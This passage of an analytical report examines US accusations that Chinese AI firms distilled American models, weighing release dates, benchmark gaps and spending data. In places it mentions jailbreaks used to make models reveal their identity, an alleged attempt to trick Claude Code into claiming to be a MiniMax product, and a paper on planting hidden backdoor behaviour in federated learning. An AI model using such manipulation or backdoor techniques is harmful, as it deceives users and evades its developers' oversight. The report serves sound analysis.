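| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5, and five models from the GPT-5 series | Step 4: coding, work as an agent |
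| Z.AI (Zhipu) | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus | – |

The agencies also say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They say the companies' software switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and checked the quality of the answers for signs that the provider had tampered with them.

These findings come with little evidence. The entry on DeepSeek names twelve teacher models, but it gives no number of exchanges, no sample prompts and no explanation of how the agencies know which outputs were used to train which student model. It cites only DeepSeek's technical report on V3.

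Some of the agencies' information may have come from the American companies. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, Moonshot sought skills including agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis and computer vision, which is close to the list Anthropic had published in February. Other details, such as the checks for tampering, would be hard to see in customer traffic alone, so the agencies may also have had their own sources.

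DeepSeek's technical report put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million. The agencies behind the advisory call this figure misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data. Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, calls this the sharpest line in the document. But the data would have been cheap. At Claude Sonnet's list price, 10 billion output tokens cost $150,000, less than 3% of $5.6 million. If DeepSeek did distil, the more important omission is what American developers had spent building the models it distilled.

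### Teachers that came out after their students

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, most of the twelve models that the agencies list as their teachers did not exist yet.

| Teacher models listed for DeepSeek | Public release | First DeepSeek release they could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | March 2023, May 2024 | V3 (December 2024), R1 (January 2025) |
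| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324 (March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | April and May 2025 | R1-0528 (May 2025) |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

(The table leaves out "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI has not released models under exactly those names.)

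Later revisions explain part of the problem, because DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 for updated versions. If all of these versions are counted, every teacher model has a possible student. Some of the gaps between release dates are very short, though. R1-0528 came out six days after Claude Sonnet 4, and V3.1 about two weeks after GPT-5.

The agencies date this distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the end of September 2025. Revisions of R1 do not explain the discrepancy, and the agencies' description of R1 as "released in early 2025" suggests that they meant the original. The MiniMax entry has a similar problem, because MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. A later version, M2.1, could have used Gemini 3 Pro.

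The most likely explanation is that the agencies merged material from several campaigns and attached it to the best-known model names. That would be careless, but the campaigns could still have happened. The list is poor evidence of what the R1 that became famous in January 2025 was trained on.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are the only teachers on the list that clearly came out early enough to have helped train R1, and neither writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model, is not on the list. The agencies say in general terms that DeepSeek targeted reasoning, but the nine skills they list for the company do not include mathematics or competitive programming, where R1 did especially well.

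The Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and build on, so not every entry is a case of unauthorised distillation. The agencies also state that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late for that. The entry gives no date or amount that would settle the disagreement.

### The claim that distillation is the core

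The agencies' most consequential claim is that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' model development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

The volume of distilled data that the agencies report could have contributed a lot or a little to the student model. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 10 billion distilled tokens would have added less than 0.1% to that total. But fine-tuning data is always small next to pre-training data, and student models have gained a great deal from datasets of 10 billion tokens or far fewer.

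One report describes what happened to a developer when distillation got harder. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible.

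A delay would be expected if Z.AI depended on American outputs, but the explanation for the delay comes from a single anonymous source. In the same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and credited its performance to a new design. People familiar with Moonshot's plans were more worried about computing power. They expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost access to processors abroad.

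Officials and industry insiders disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one of several factors, including engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The White House had made a more limited claim in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) describes the memo.

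### What the Chinese government knew and encouraged

The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". In American intelligence reports, "likely" conventionally means a probability of roughly 55% to 80%, though the agencies do not say whether they meant that here. Accusing the government of knowing about the activity is also weaker than accusing it of directing the activity. CyberScoop summarises the agencies' position as saying that leaders in Beijing tacitly encouraged the companies without giving orders.

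*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry but do not tell companies to distil American models. One of its examples is *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a policy that China's industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies posted in January.

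Distillation appears in that policy's guidance on computing resources, where the ministry advises manufacturers to run tasks such as training, fine-tuning and distillation in the cloud and to put lightweight models on factory equipment. This is distillation in its original sense, as a way to compress a model. The advice would apply equally to a company distilling Alibaba's Qwen or Claude.

Chinese officials knew of the accusations by the summer of 2026. Reuters reports that US Commerce Department officials raised them with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Later that month, China's commerce ministry said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train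 AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Thinking Machines' use of Kimi K2.5 is one such case, although Kimi's licence allowed it. This doesn't show whether officials knew in 2024 or 2025 what particular companies were collecting.

### Chinese papers that name their teachers

Chinese researchers have often openly described distilling American models. For its November 2026 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. One of the papers is the Shanghai Jiao Tong University study in which researchers distilled o1.

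In another paper, from April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored the answers and trained smaller Qwen models on them. In a third paper, from February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, then used the plans to train a smaller model to coordinate the agents.

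A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they can pay once for an American model's answer to a hard question, then reuse it in training as often as they like.

The Alibaba paper is valuable evidence because the company that makes Qwen published it, so nobody has to infer from account data who sent the requests or what happened to the answers. But it does not show what went into Alibaba's flagship models. The student models were small, the teacher models were no longer the best available, and Western researchers publish similar work without causing a scandal.

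The number of documents does not measure how common the practice is, since some of them are government policies that name no American model. Published papers are also a biased sample, because a developer that used proxy resellers to collect Claude's answers covertly is unlikely to describe the project in a journal.

### Military research

Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents on military uses. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems* reports that researchers in military and security-linked institutions used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train specialised systems that need little computing power and can run locally.

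*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of Chinese papers for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington. In one of the clearest cases, members of a military unit, possibly part of the Rocket Force, distilled GPT-3.5 into small models that summarise computer code. They reported that the small models did not differ significantly from GPT-3.5 in accuracy, completeness or concision. In another, researchers from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police had OpenAI's InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, answer each question eight times. They then corrected the weaker answers by hand and trained their own model on the result. A third group distilled Claude into a classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media.

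These examples show that institutions have trained on the outputs of American companies' models, though the companies would not knowingly sell these institutions access. The results were narrow tools distilled from old models. Cheung points out that papers appear one or two years after the work, so they show only the minimum that Chinese institutions can do.

Some of Cheung's other evidence is weaker. Cheung cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an example of researchers concealing where a model came from, but the paper's title and Cheung's own note describe a different problem. In federated learning, several parties train one model together without sharing their data, and a dishonest party can plant hidden behaviour in it. The researchers used distillation to make that tampering harder to detect, not to copy an American model. Three of the study's notes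 are also attached to the wrong claims, which makes the study harder to check.

Cheung is inconsistent about how much distillation matters, calling it "essential" to the rise of Chinese models in the summary but important and "not decisive" in the conclusion. The papers better support the second statement. Most of the public-security research in the review involved distilling Chinese models, and nothing in the review measures how much distillation contributed to a leading commercial model.

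### DeepSeek's own account of R1

DeepSeek's answer to the accusations concerns the original R1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the company says it pre-trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books and added no synthetic data. It says the OpenAI answers in this data came with the web pages, and that it did not intentionally include any in the "cooldown", the last stage of pre-training.

Those statements cover only pre-training. DeepSeek went further in its exchanges with *Nature*'s referees, which the journal published with the study in September 2025. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers stated in those exchanges that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples that OpenAI's models had generated.

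The paper instead attributes R1's first reasoning examples to another DeepSeek model, R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek collected thousands of prompts and had R1-Zero attempt each one several times. It kept the readable attempts that ended in a correct answer, then used V3 to tidy the language. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more conversational style and checked further examples that a model generated by imitating those rewrites.

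*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Nature* version) reports scores at each stage that make that account plausible. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the replies a model gives to ordinary requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (no examples) | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
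| Base model fine-tuned on the first examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| Finished R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without a teacher's examples, and it came close to the finished R1 model in mathematics and beat it on science questions. If the scores are accurate, DeepSeek did not need to collect o1's reasoning traces to reach this level.

However, R1-Zero handled ordinary requests poorly, and the account leaves more room for an outside model to have taught R1 that skill. For tasks that need little reasoning, R1's training reused examples from V3's fine-tuning. Neither a denial about pre-training nor one about OpenAI's *reasoning* examples covers this reused data or rules out answers from Claude or Gemini.

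The US agencies also list writing and question answering among the skills at issue for DeepSeek, so their claims and DeepSeek's account conflict less than they seem to. DeepSeek could have fine-tuned V3 on GPT-4o's essays and legal answers and still have told the referees the truth about reasoning. Outsiders cannot check because DeepSeek has not published the training data. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post introducing a published critique of the study, lists this among its main objections. DeepSeek's account also describes only the original R1, so it does not answer the charges about later models.

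### Models that call themselves Claude or ChatGPT

Some researchers have looked for signs of distillation in the finished models. Cheung describes a study by Lee and colleagues, led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that used jailbreaks to get past what several models had been trained to say about themselves. Qwen-Max introduced itself as "Claude, an AI assistant created by Anthropic", and DeepSeek-V3 replied that OpenAI had created it. Those two models and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus scored at or near the top of the team's scale of suspected distillation.

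Cheung takes this as proof that the models were distilled from Western ones. But when asked who made it, a language model gives the answer that its training made likely, and since late 2022 the web has filled with conversations in which an assistant names OpenAI. In December 2023, xAI's Grok refused a request by citing OpenAI's usage policy. An xAI engineer explained that the company had accidentally picked up ChatGPT outputs from the web, and hardly anyone accused xAI of a distillation campaign.

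DeepSeek-V3's answer fits this explanation, given what DeepSeek admits about its web data. Lee and colleagues' other finding, that base models showed more signs of distillation than finished ones, also fits, because base models have had only pre-training. The simpler reason may be that base models haven't been trained in what to call themselves. Qwen-Max's answer is harder to attribute to web data, because public conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude are presumably much rarer than those that mention ChatGPT.

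The test can also miss distillation, because a developer can delete every answer that names the teacher. The US agencies report that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product. If that worked, the answers MiniMax collected would have named MiniMax.

Anthropic alleges that Moonshot relayed some customers' requests to Claude. If it did, a tester who used Moonshot's service to ask Kimi which model it was might have been talking to Claude. Testers can avoid this by running downloaded weights on their own computers.

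### Classifiers of style

Classifiers can look for similarities in writing style, which are harder to remove from a model's output than another model's name. In March 2025 Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, trained three classifiers to recognise the styles of Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models, and accepted an attribution only when all three agreed. The classifiers attributed 74.2% of the texts from DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI.

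Microsoft openly trained Phi-4, a small model, on large amounts of synthetic data, with GPT-4 as a teacher. Yet the classifiers matched almost none of Phi-4's texts to any of the four families, and Copyleaks concluded that Microsoft had trained it independently. A low score therefore does not rule out distillation. A high score is ambiguous too, since R1 could have picked up the same style from text on the web.

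Scores for overall similarity have the same weakness. Two models may give similar answers because one learned from the other, both learned from a third, or both were trained on the same web pages and for the same benchmarks. To interpret a score, a researcher needs to know how similar two models become without deliberate distillation. That is hard to measure because every recent model has been trained on some AI-generated text.

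### Telling distillation from web text

The two explanations make different predictions in some cases, and a better test would concentrate on those.

| Comparison | If the resemblance comes from the web | If the developer collected the teacher's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and finished model | Present in the base model | Appears or grows during fine-tuning |
| A teacher released after the student's web data ends | No special resemblance | Resemblance to that teacher |
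| Tasks whose text seldom reaches the web, such as long sequences of tool calls | Weak | Strong |
| Marks that the provider put only in suspected accounts' answers | Absent | Present |

Researchers can make the first comparison when a developer publishes both the base and fine-tuned versions of a model, as DeepSeek did with V3. The comparison needs a control, because fine-tuning may bring out a style that the base model had already learned. A researcher could fine-tune the same base model on conversations written by people and see whether the resemblance to OpenAI's models still appears.

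The comparisons of dates and tasks can point to a particular teacher, but they cannot show how its outputs reached the student. Anyone can download public datasets of model answers, and some resellers sell their customers' conversations. The developer could also have trained on the outputs of another follower's model. Any of these routes might leave the same traces as a campaign that used fraudulent accounts.

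A provider can watermark a model's text by biasing its choice of words according to a secret rule, which a statistical test can later detect. Another model trained on enough of that text may show the same bias. In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, according to Cheung. That would be stronger evidence than a model's name for itself, but it has a similar limit, because an ordinary watermark is also present in every answer that customers post online. Without the details of the test, nobody can tell whether the Chinese developers collected the marked text from the American models or crawled it from the web.

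Marks specific to an account would be the strongest evidence that a student was trained on a provider's answers. The provider could give suspected accounts answers with an unusual but harmless pattern, such as a rare way of naming variables in code, that no other customer receives. If the pattern later appeared in a student much more often than in comparable models, the web would be an unlikely source unless those customers had published or resold the answers. Only the provider could set up this test, and it would have an interest in the result. To address that concern, it could give an independent laboratory a description of the marks before the student's release and let the laboratory do the testing.

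## What the gap between leaders and followers says about distillation

Traces of a teacher model in a finished model can show where some of its training text came from, but not how much that text helped. The gap between leaders and followers is another kind of evidence. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, yet their best models are usually only months behind. US officials attribute the small gap mainly to distillation, while people familiar with the Chinese developers attribute it to several factors.

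### How the gap is measured

The most widely cited figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It reports that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which turns results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The index gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assumes that:

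expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points stronger should score 73%. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Epoch looks for the values that best predict all the observed scores at once. This allows comparisons between models that took different tests. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

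Analysts usually convert points into time by asking how long ago the leaders had the follower's current score. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the leaders by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026.

An eight-point gap should correspond to about seven months rather than four, because the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The method probably explains the difference. For *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, Epoch AI took the best open model on each day from 1 January to 28 May and found the last date on which the leading model was "not significantly better". ECI scores are uncertain by several points, so an open model can count as level with a leader that scored somewhat higher. The lag is longer on raw scores. Kimi K2.6 reached 151.6 in April 2026,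 five months after Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

### Kimi K3 and the models after it

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, after Epoch's four-month comparison ended. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a front-end coding test. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

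The size of the gap depends heavily on the tests. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, 24 measured vision or work as an agent, and K3 beat Fable 5 on 12. When Epoch ran its own difficult mathematics test, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. scaling01 used the available results to calculate a preliminary score for K3 of 155.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about level with the American models of February. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a later report from the Washington research organisation SCSP, gives K3 158 points and Fable 5 163.

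Others have also estimated the gap. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, uses its own aggregate measure, and The Decoder reports a range from Britain's AI Security Institute. Nathan Lambert gave a practitioner's judgement in Interconnects just after K3 appeared. Raschka (2026) gives the most recent figure in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measuring how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

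| Source | Follower | Time behind the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| British institute, in The Decoder | Open models, 2026 | 4–7 months (6–10 in early 2025) |
| scaling01, using ECI | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 months |
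| scaling01, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Lambert, in Interconnects | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3–5 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

The two estimates by scaling01 are for the same model in the same week, but they differ by a factor of three or more. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up more than half the weight of the Artificial Analysis index, a popular ranking, and these are among the skills Chinese developers have worked on hardest.

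Artificial Analysis revised its index in late October, adding real software engineering, scientific research and more tests that developers cannot see in advance. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"; Qi, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the new version, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47. Kimi fell from fourth place to twelfth, though the model had not changed. Qi, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, thinks the new tests revealed a difference in ability that the old ones had missed.

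Raschka's 93 days and an 18-point deficit can both be right. A lag of this kind measures the time since the leaders passed the follower's level, not how far ahead they are now. If a leader releases a better model the day before a follower matches the leader's previous one, the lag is one day, however much better the new model is. For the same reason, a percentage like the "around 3 percent" gap in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) can't be read as a length of time.

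### Other reasons for a small gap

Followers can gain on leaders without using their outputs. Moonshot says that new designs and better training recipes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. Part of K3's design grew out of published academic work. In Interconnects, Lambert traces one component to an idea from late 2024 that several developers had adopted by mid-2026. K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4.

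Knowing that something can be done also helps followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several developers likewise built reasoning models within months of o1's release.

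Chips and people also affect the gap. Lambert notes that Chinese developers have had fewer customers to serve, so they can use more of their computing power for training, and some of them get processors by evading export controls. CNAS (2026), another Washington research organisation, lists three ways China has tried to overcome its shortage of computing power: smuggled, rented and domestically made chips; industrial espionage; and distillation. All three could narrow the gap at the same time.

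Computing power alone doesn't determine the ranking either. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, but Raschka puts its open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind the frontier, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's engineers may be better at building models, or Moonshot may have learned more from Claude and GPT than Amazon did.

The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary ECI falls exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. That weakens the idea that a sudden burst of distillation produced K3. It doesn't count against distillation in general, because the trend line would already include the effect if Chinese developers have been distilling for years.

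Comparing companies is slightly more informative. By Anthropic's counts, the companies that collected the most don't tend to have the best models, though they should if distillation were the main cause of progress. MiniMax had nearly four times as many exchanges as Moonshot in the February disclosure, but Lambert's July list of the eight strongest developers ranks Moonshot third and omits MiniMax. Alibaba's total for May to July was over 40 times Zhipu's for 17 days in June and July, yet Zhipu came fifth and Alibaba eighth. The comparison is crude, since the periods differ, the counts cover only Claude, and a company that is further behind has more reason to distil. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that the volume of distillation largely decides which followers do well.

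### Lambert's case that the effect is real but limited

In February 2026, Lambert estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought that much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of training. For comparison, the fine-tuning dataset for his own model, Olmo 3, had about 20 billion tokens.

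He still didn't consider it crucial. Answers from a teacher model that looks promising can make the student model worse, and reinforcement learning has to use the student's own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power in that stage, and text from Claude can't replace them.

Lambert also describes distillation as a way to get more computing power. A developer that can't buy enough processors can pay for the output of another company's model, running on that company's processors. The price of this output is a poor guide to its value. At Claude Sonnet's list price, 150 to 400 billion output tokens cost $2 million to $6 million, which is small next to the $141 million that MiniMax alone spent on computing for research and development in a year. But MiniMax could not have produced the same text by spending $6 million on its own processors, because it had no model as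 good as Claude to run on them.

Lambert's argument about reinforcement learning is stronger, and the experiments on R1-Zero support it. It implies a limit on what distillation can do in one stage of training, but it doesn't establish how much worse the final model would be if the earlier stage had used poorer examples. Lambert doubted that anyone could easily express the benefit of distillation in months.

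### Millidge's case that followers could manage without it

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in June 2026 that cutting off access to American models would not slow Chinese developers very much. In his view, American companies do something similar to distillation when they pay human experts, through firms such as Scale and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese developers take such material from American models because it is cheaper, but China has plenty of experts they could pay instead if they had to.

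Millidge also argues that distilled examples mostly give reinforcement learning a starting point. A developer without them can have its model try each problem many times, train it on the successful attempts and repeat. This wastes some computing power, but it works: R1-Zero learned to reason without any examples. He says developers are usually held back by a lack of varied tasks, reliable ways to check answers, and protection against models that find ways to cheat.

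Closed models can help with those problems too, which weakens Millidge's argument. Anthropic says that Zhipu had Claude write tasks with solutions and tests, and that several developers used Claude for grading. The argument applies to example answers, the narrow kind of distillation, and much less to these other uses of a teacher. R1-Zero is also a better precedent for mathematics, where checking an answer is easy, than for long office or research tasks.

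Replacing the teacher with human experts would also take time. Millidge calls hiring people "expensive slow and annoying", and says that Zyphra prefers to distil for that reason. If the switch delayed each new model by three months, followers could keep improving and still fall much further behind. His claim that they would not stop improving is therefore better supported than his claim that they would not slow down substantially.

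### Epoch's estimate of the saving in computing power

*Keeping up with the GPTs* comes closest to quantifying the benefit of distillation. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay examines whether followers can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the leaders' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders. Epoch AI doubts that the first two help followers more, because leaders can hire the best researchers, run more experiments and read what followers publish.

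Distillation looks more promising. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the distilled models reached science scores that would otherwise have required several times as much pre-training, and the saving in mathematics was orders of magnitude larger. Olmo 3 outperformed comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens, though its recipe included other improvements besides distillation. Epoch guesses from these and similar cases that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broad ability by several times, but probably not tenfold.

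Epoch calls its evidence patchy and warns that the smaller the student, the harder it is to pass on a teacher's abilities. It also cites OpenAI's mini models. Users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 probably had several times as many parameters. But in that case the leader benefited from distillation. If leaders distil their unreleased models as effectively as followers distil the released ones, both save computing power and followers gain less of an advantage.

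Even so, a saving of several-fold but less than tenfold would be large compared with the gap. If, for illustration, the combined effect of more computing power and better methods at the frontier grows tenfold each year, a threefold saving would be worth log 3 / log 10 of a year, or 5.7 months, and a fivefold saving 8.4 months. Without that saving, a follower now five months behind might be 11 to 13 months behind. These figures are closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because they assume that the saving applies to everything the model can do, which Epoch thinks is unlikely, and that followers have no substitute for the leaders' outputs.

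### What MiniMax and Z.ai spent

A follower that learns from leaders should need fewer experiments. Most of a developer's research computing goes to trying out ideas, generating data and training models that it never releases, and only a small part goes to the final training runs of released models. If followers can skip some of the exploration, final runs should take a larger share of their computing.

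Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) combines those figures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
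| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax fits the prediction, and it was also the heaviest user of Claude in Anthropic's February disclosure. Z.ai is close to OpenAI. Denain and Wu consider the result inconclusive because it rests on three companies and has wide margins of error.

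Two further facts weigh against reading MiniMax's share as a sign of distillation. A large part of its training cost came from Hailuo, which generates video, something Claude does not do. Without Hailuo, the share falls to about 12%, though that figure is somewhat too low because the total still includes research on video. The dates also fit poorly, since US agencies place MiniMax's distillation in late 2025 and the spending period ended that September.

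The share of computing spent on final runs may also be the wrong thing to compare. OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai, so Z.ai ran far fewer experiments even though it spent a similar share on them. It might have managed with so few because it learned from the leaders, or it might have been unable to afford more. A company that buys examples from a closed model may not record the cost as research computing, which would raise the share spent on final runs even if it ran just as many experiments.

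### Whether followers slowed when access was cut

If distillation matters, followers should slow down when they lose access to a teacher. OpenAI began blocking its API in mainland China in July 2024 and hid o1's reasoning traces from the model's release that September. Google replaced Gemini's visible traces with summaries in May 2025. In September 2025, Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they were based.

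The gap did not widen after OpenAI's block. By SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch's chart, it shrank from about 26 ECI points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But this was a poor test of what happens without a teacher model to distill from, because the extraction that Microsoft linked to DeepSeek took place in late 2024, months after the block began.

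The events of 2025 look more like a slowdown at first. By SCSP's reading, the gap had grown to about nine points by November 2025. The table follows the leading Chinese models from then on, using Epoch's scores for all but K3, which has a preliminary figure from scaling01. The last column names an American model that had already beaten each score.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI | Yearly rate of gain since the row above | Earlier American model with a higher score |
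|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | – | o3, 3.3 months before |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 2 points | o3, 7.5 months before |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 11 points | GPT-5, 5.7 months before |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 15 points | Gemini 3 Pro, 5.0 months before |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 155.5 | 16 points | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5.3 months before |

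The followers' progress nearly stopped between July and December 2025, then recovered to slightly more than the leaders' usual 14 points a year. Google's and Anthropic's restrictions could have caused the pause. Lambert has written that a teacher's answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning behind them, so hiding the reasoning traces should make distillation harder.

The pause is weak evidence, however. A developer needs months to turn collected answers into a finished model, so a ban in September should have had most of its effect in 2026, when Chinese progress sped up. The scores are also too uncertain to establish a pause. An earlier version of Epoch's table scored DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.6, so a routine revision changed its score by more than the whole gain between July and December. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese developers had been improving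 faster than American ones since some point between August and October 2025, the period in which Anthropic's ban took effect.

Followers also kept their access. Anthropic's figures for 2026 show far more traffic from Chinese developers than it had reported before, much of it through resellers. By 2025, followers could also get reasoning traces from R1 and other open models without needing an American company's permission. These episodes therefore show that developers could get around the restrictions, but they are little evidence of what an effective cut-off would do.

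The tighter controls of autumn 2026 may provide a better test. Z.AI's missed release date is the first reported sign of an effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months, but attributes it to export controls and the state of Chinese chips as well as the crackdown on distillation. Qi adds that American developers may be pulling ahead because they use their own strongest models to speed up research. Raschka's figure of 93 days in December doesn't show a slowdown yet, and most of the models that followers would have trained on this autumn's outputs have not yet been released.

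### Data that would isolate the effect

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of distillation's share of Chinese progress, either as a percentage or in months. SCSP, which is strongly critical of Chinese distillation, accepts that benchmarks can't separate its effect from that of domestic engineering. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a domestic part and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes distillation, but also smuggled chips, purchased training tasks, espionage and the use of American models as research assistants. Even a perfect measurement of that part would therefore overstate distillation's contribution.

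The most direct evidence would come from a follower that trained its model with and without the distilled examples. The follower would need to record which teacher wrote, cleaned or graded each example. No company accused of distillation has a reason to publish such a comparison.

The leaders have some of the data needed to estimate from outside how much distillation helps a follower. Anthropic, for example, knows roughly which skills each company asked about, and when. Suppose a follower collected answers on coding but none on chemistry, and over the next six months its gap to the leaders shrank by five points in coding and two in chemistry. If the two gaps would otherwise have shrunk equally, distillation closed about three points of the coding gap. In practice, a company collects examples in the fields where it is also investing in reinforcement learning, so this estimate would probably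 be too high.

Unexpected shutdowns would help with that problem, because the follower doesn't choose when they happen. Researchers could compare companies that lost access in a given month with those that kept it, using private tests that neither group had trained for. They would need every major provider's dated token counts for each company and field, and reasonable estimates of each company's computing power. So far the providers have published only the total number of exchanges.

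## Terms of service, the law and government action

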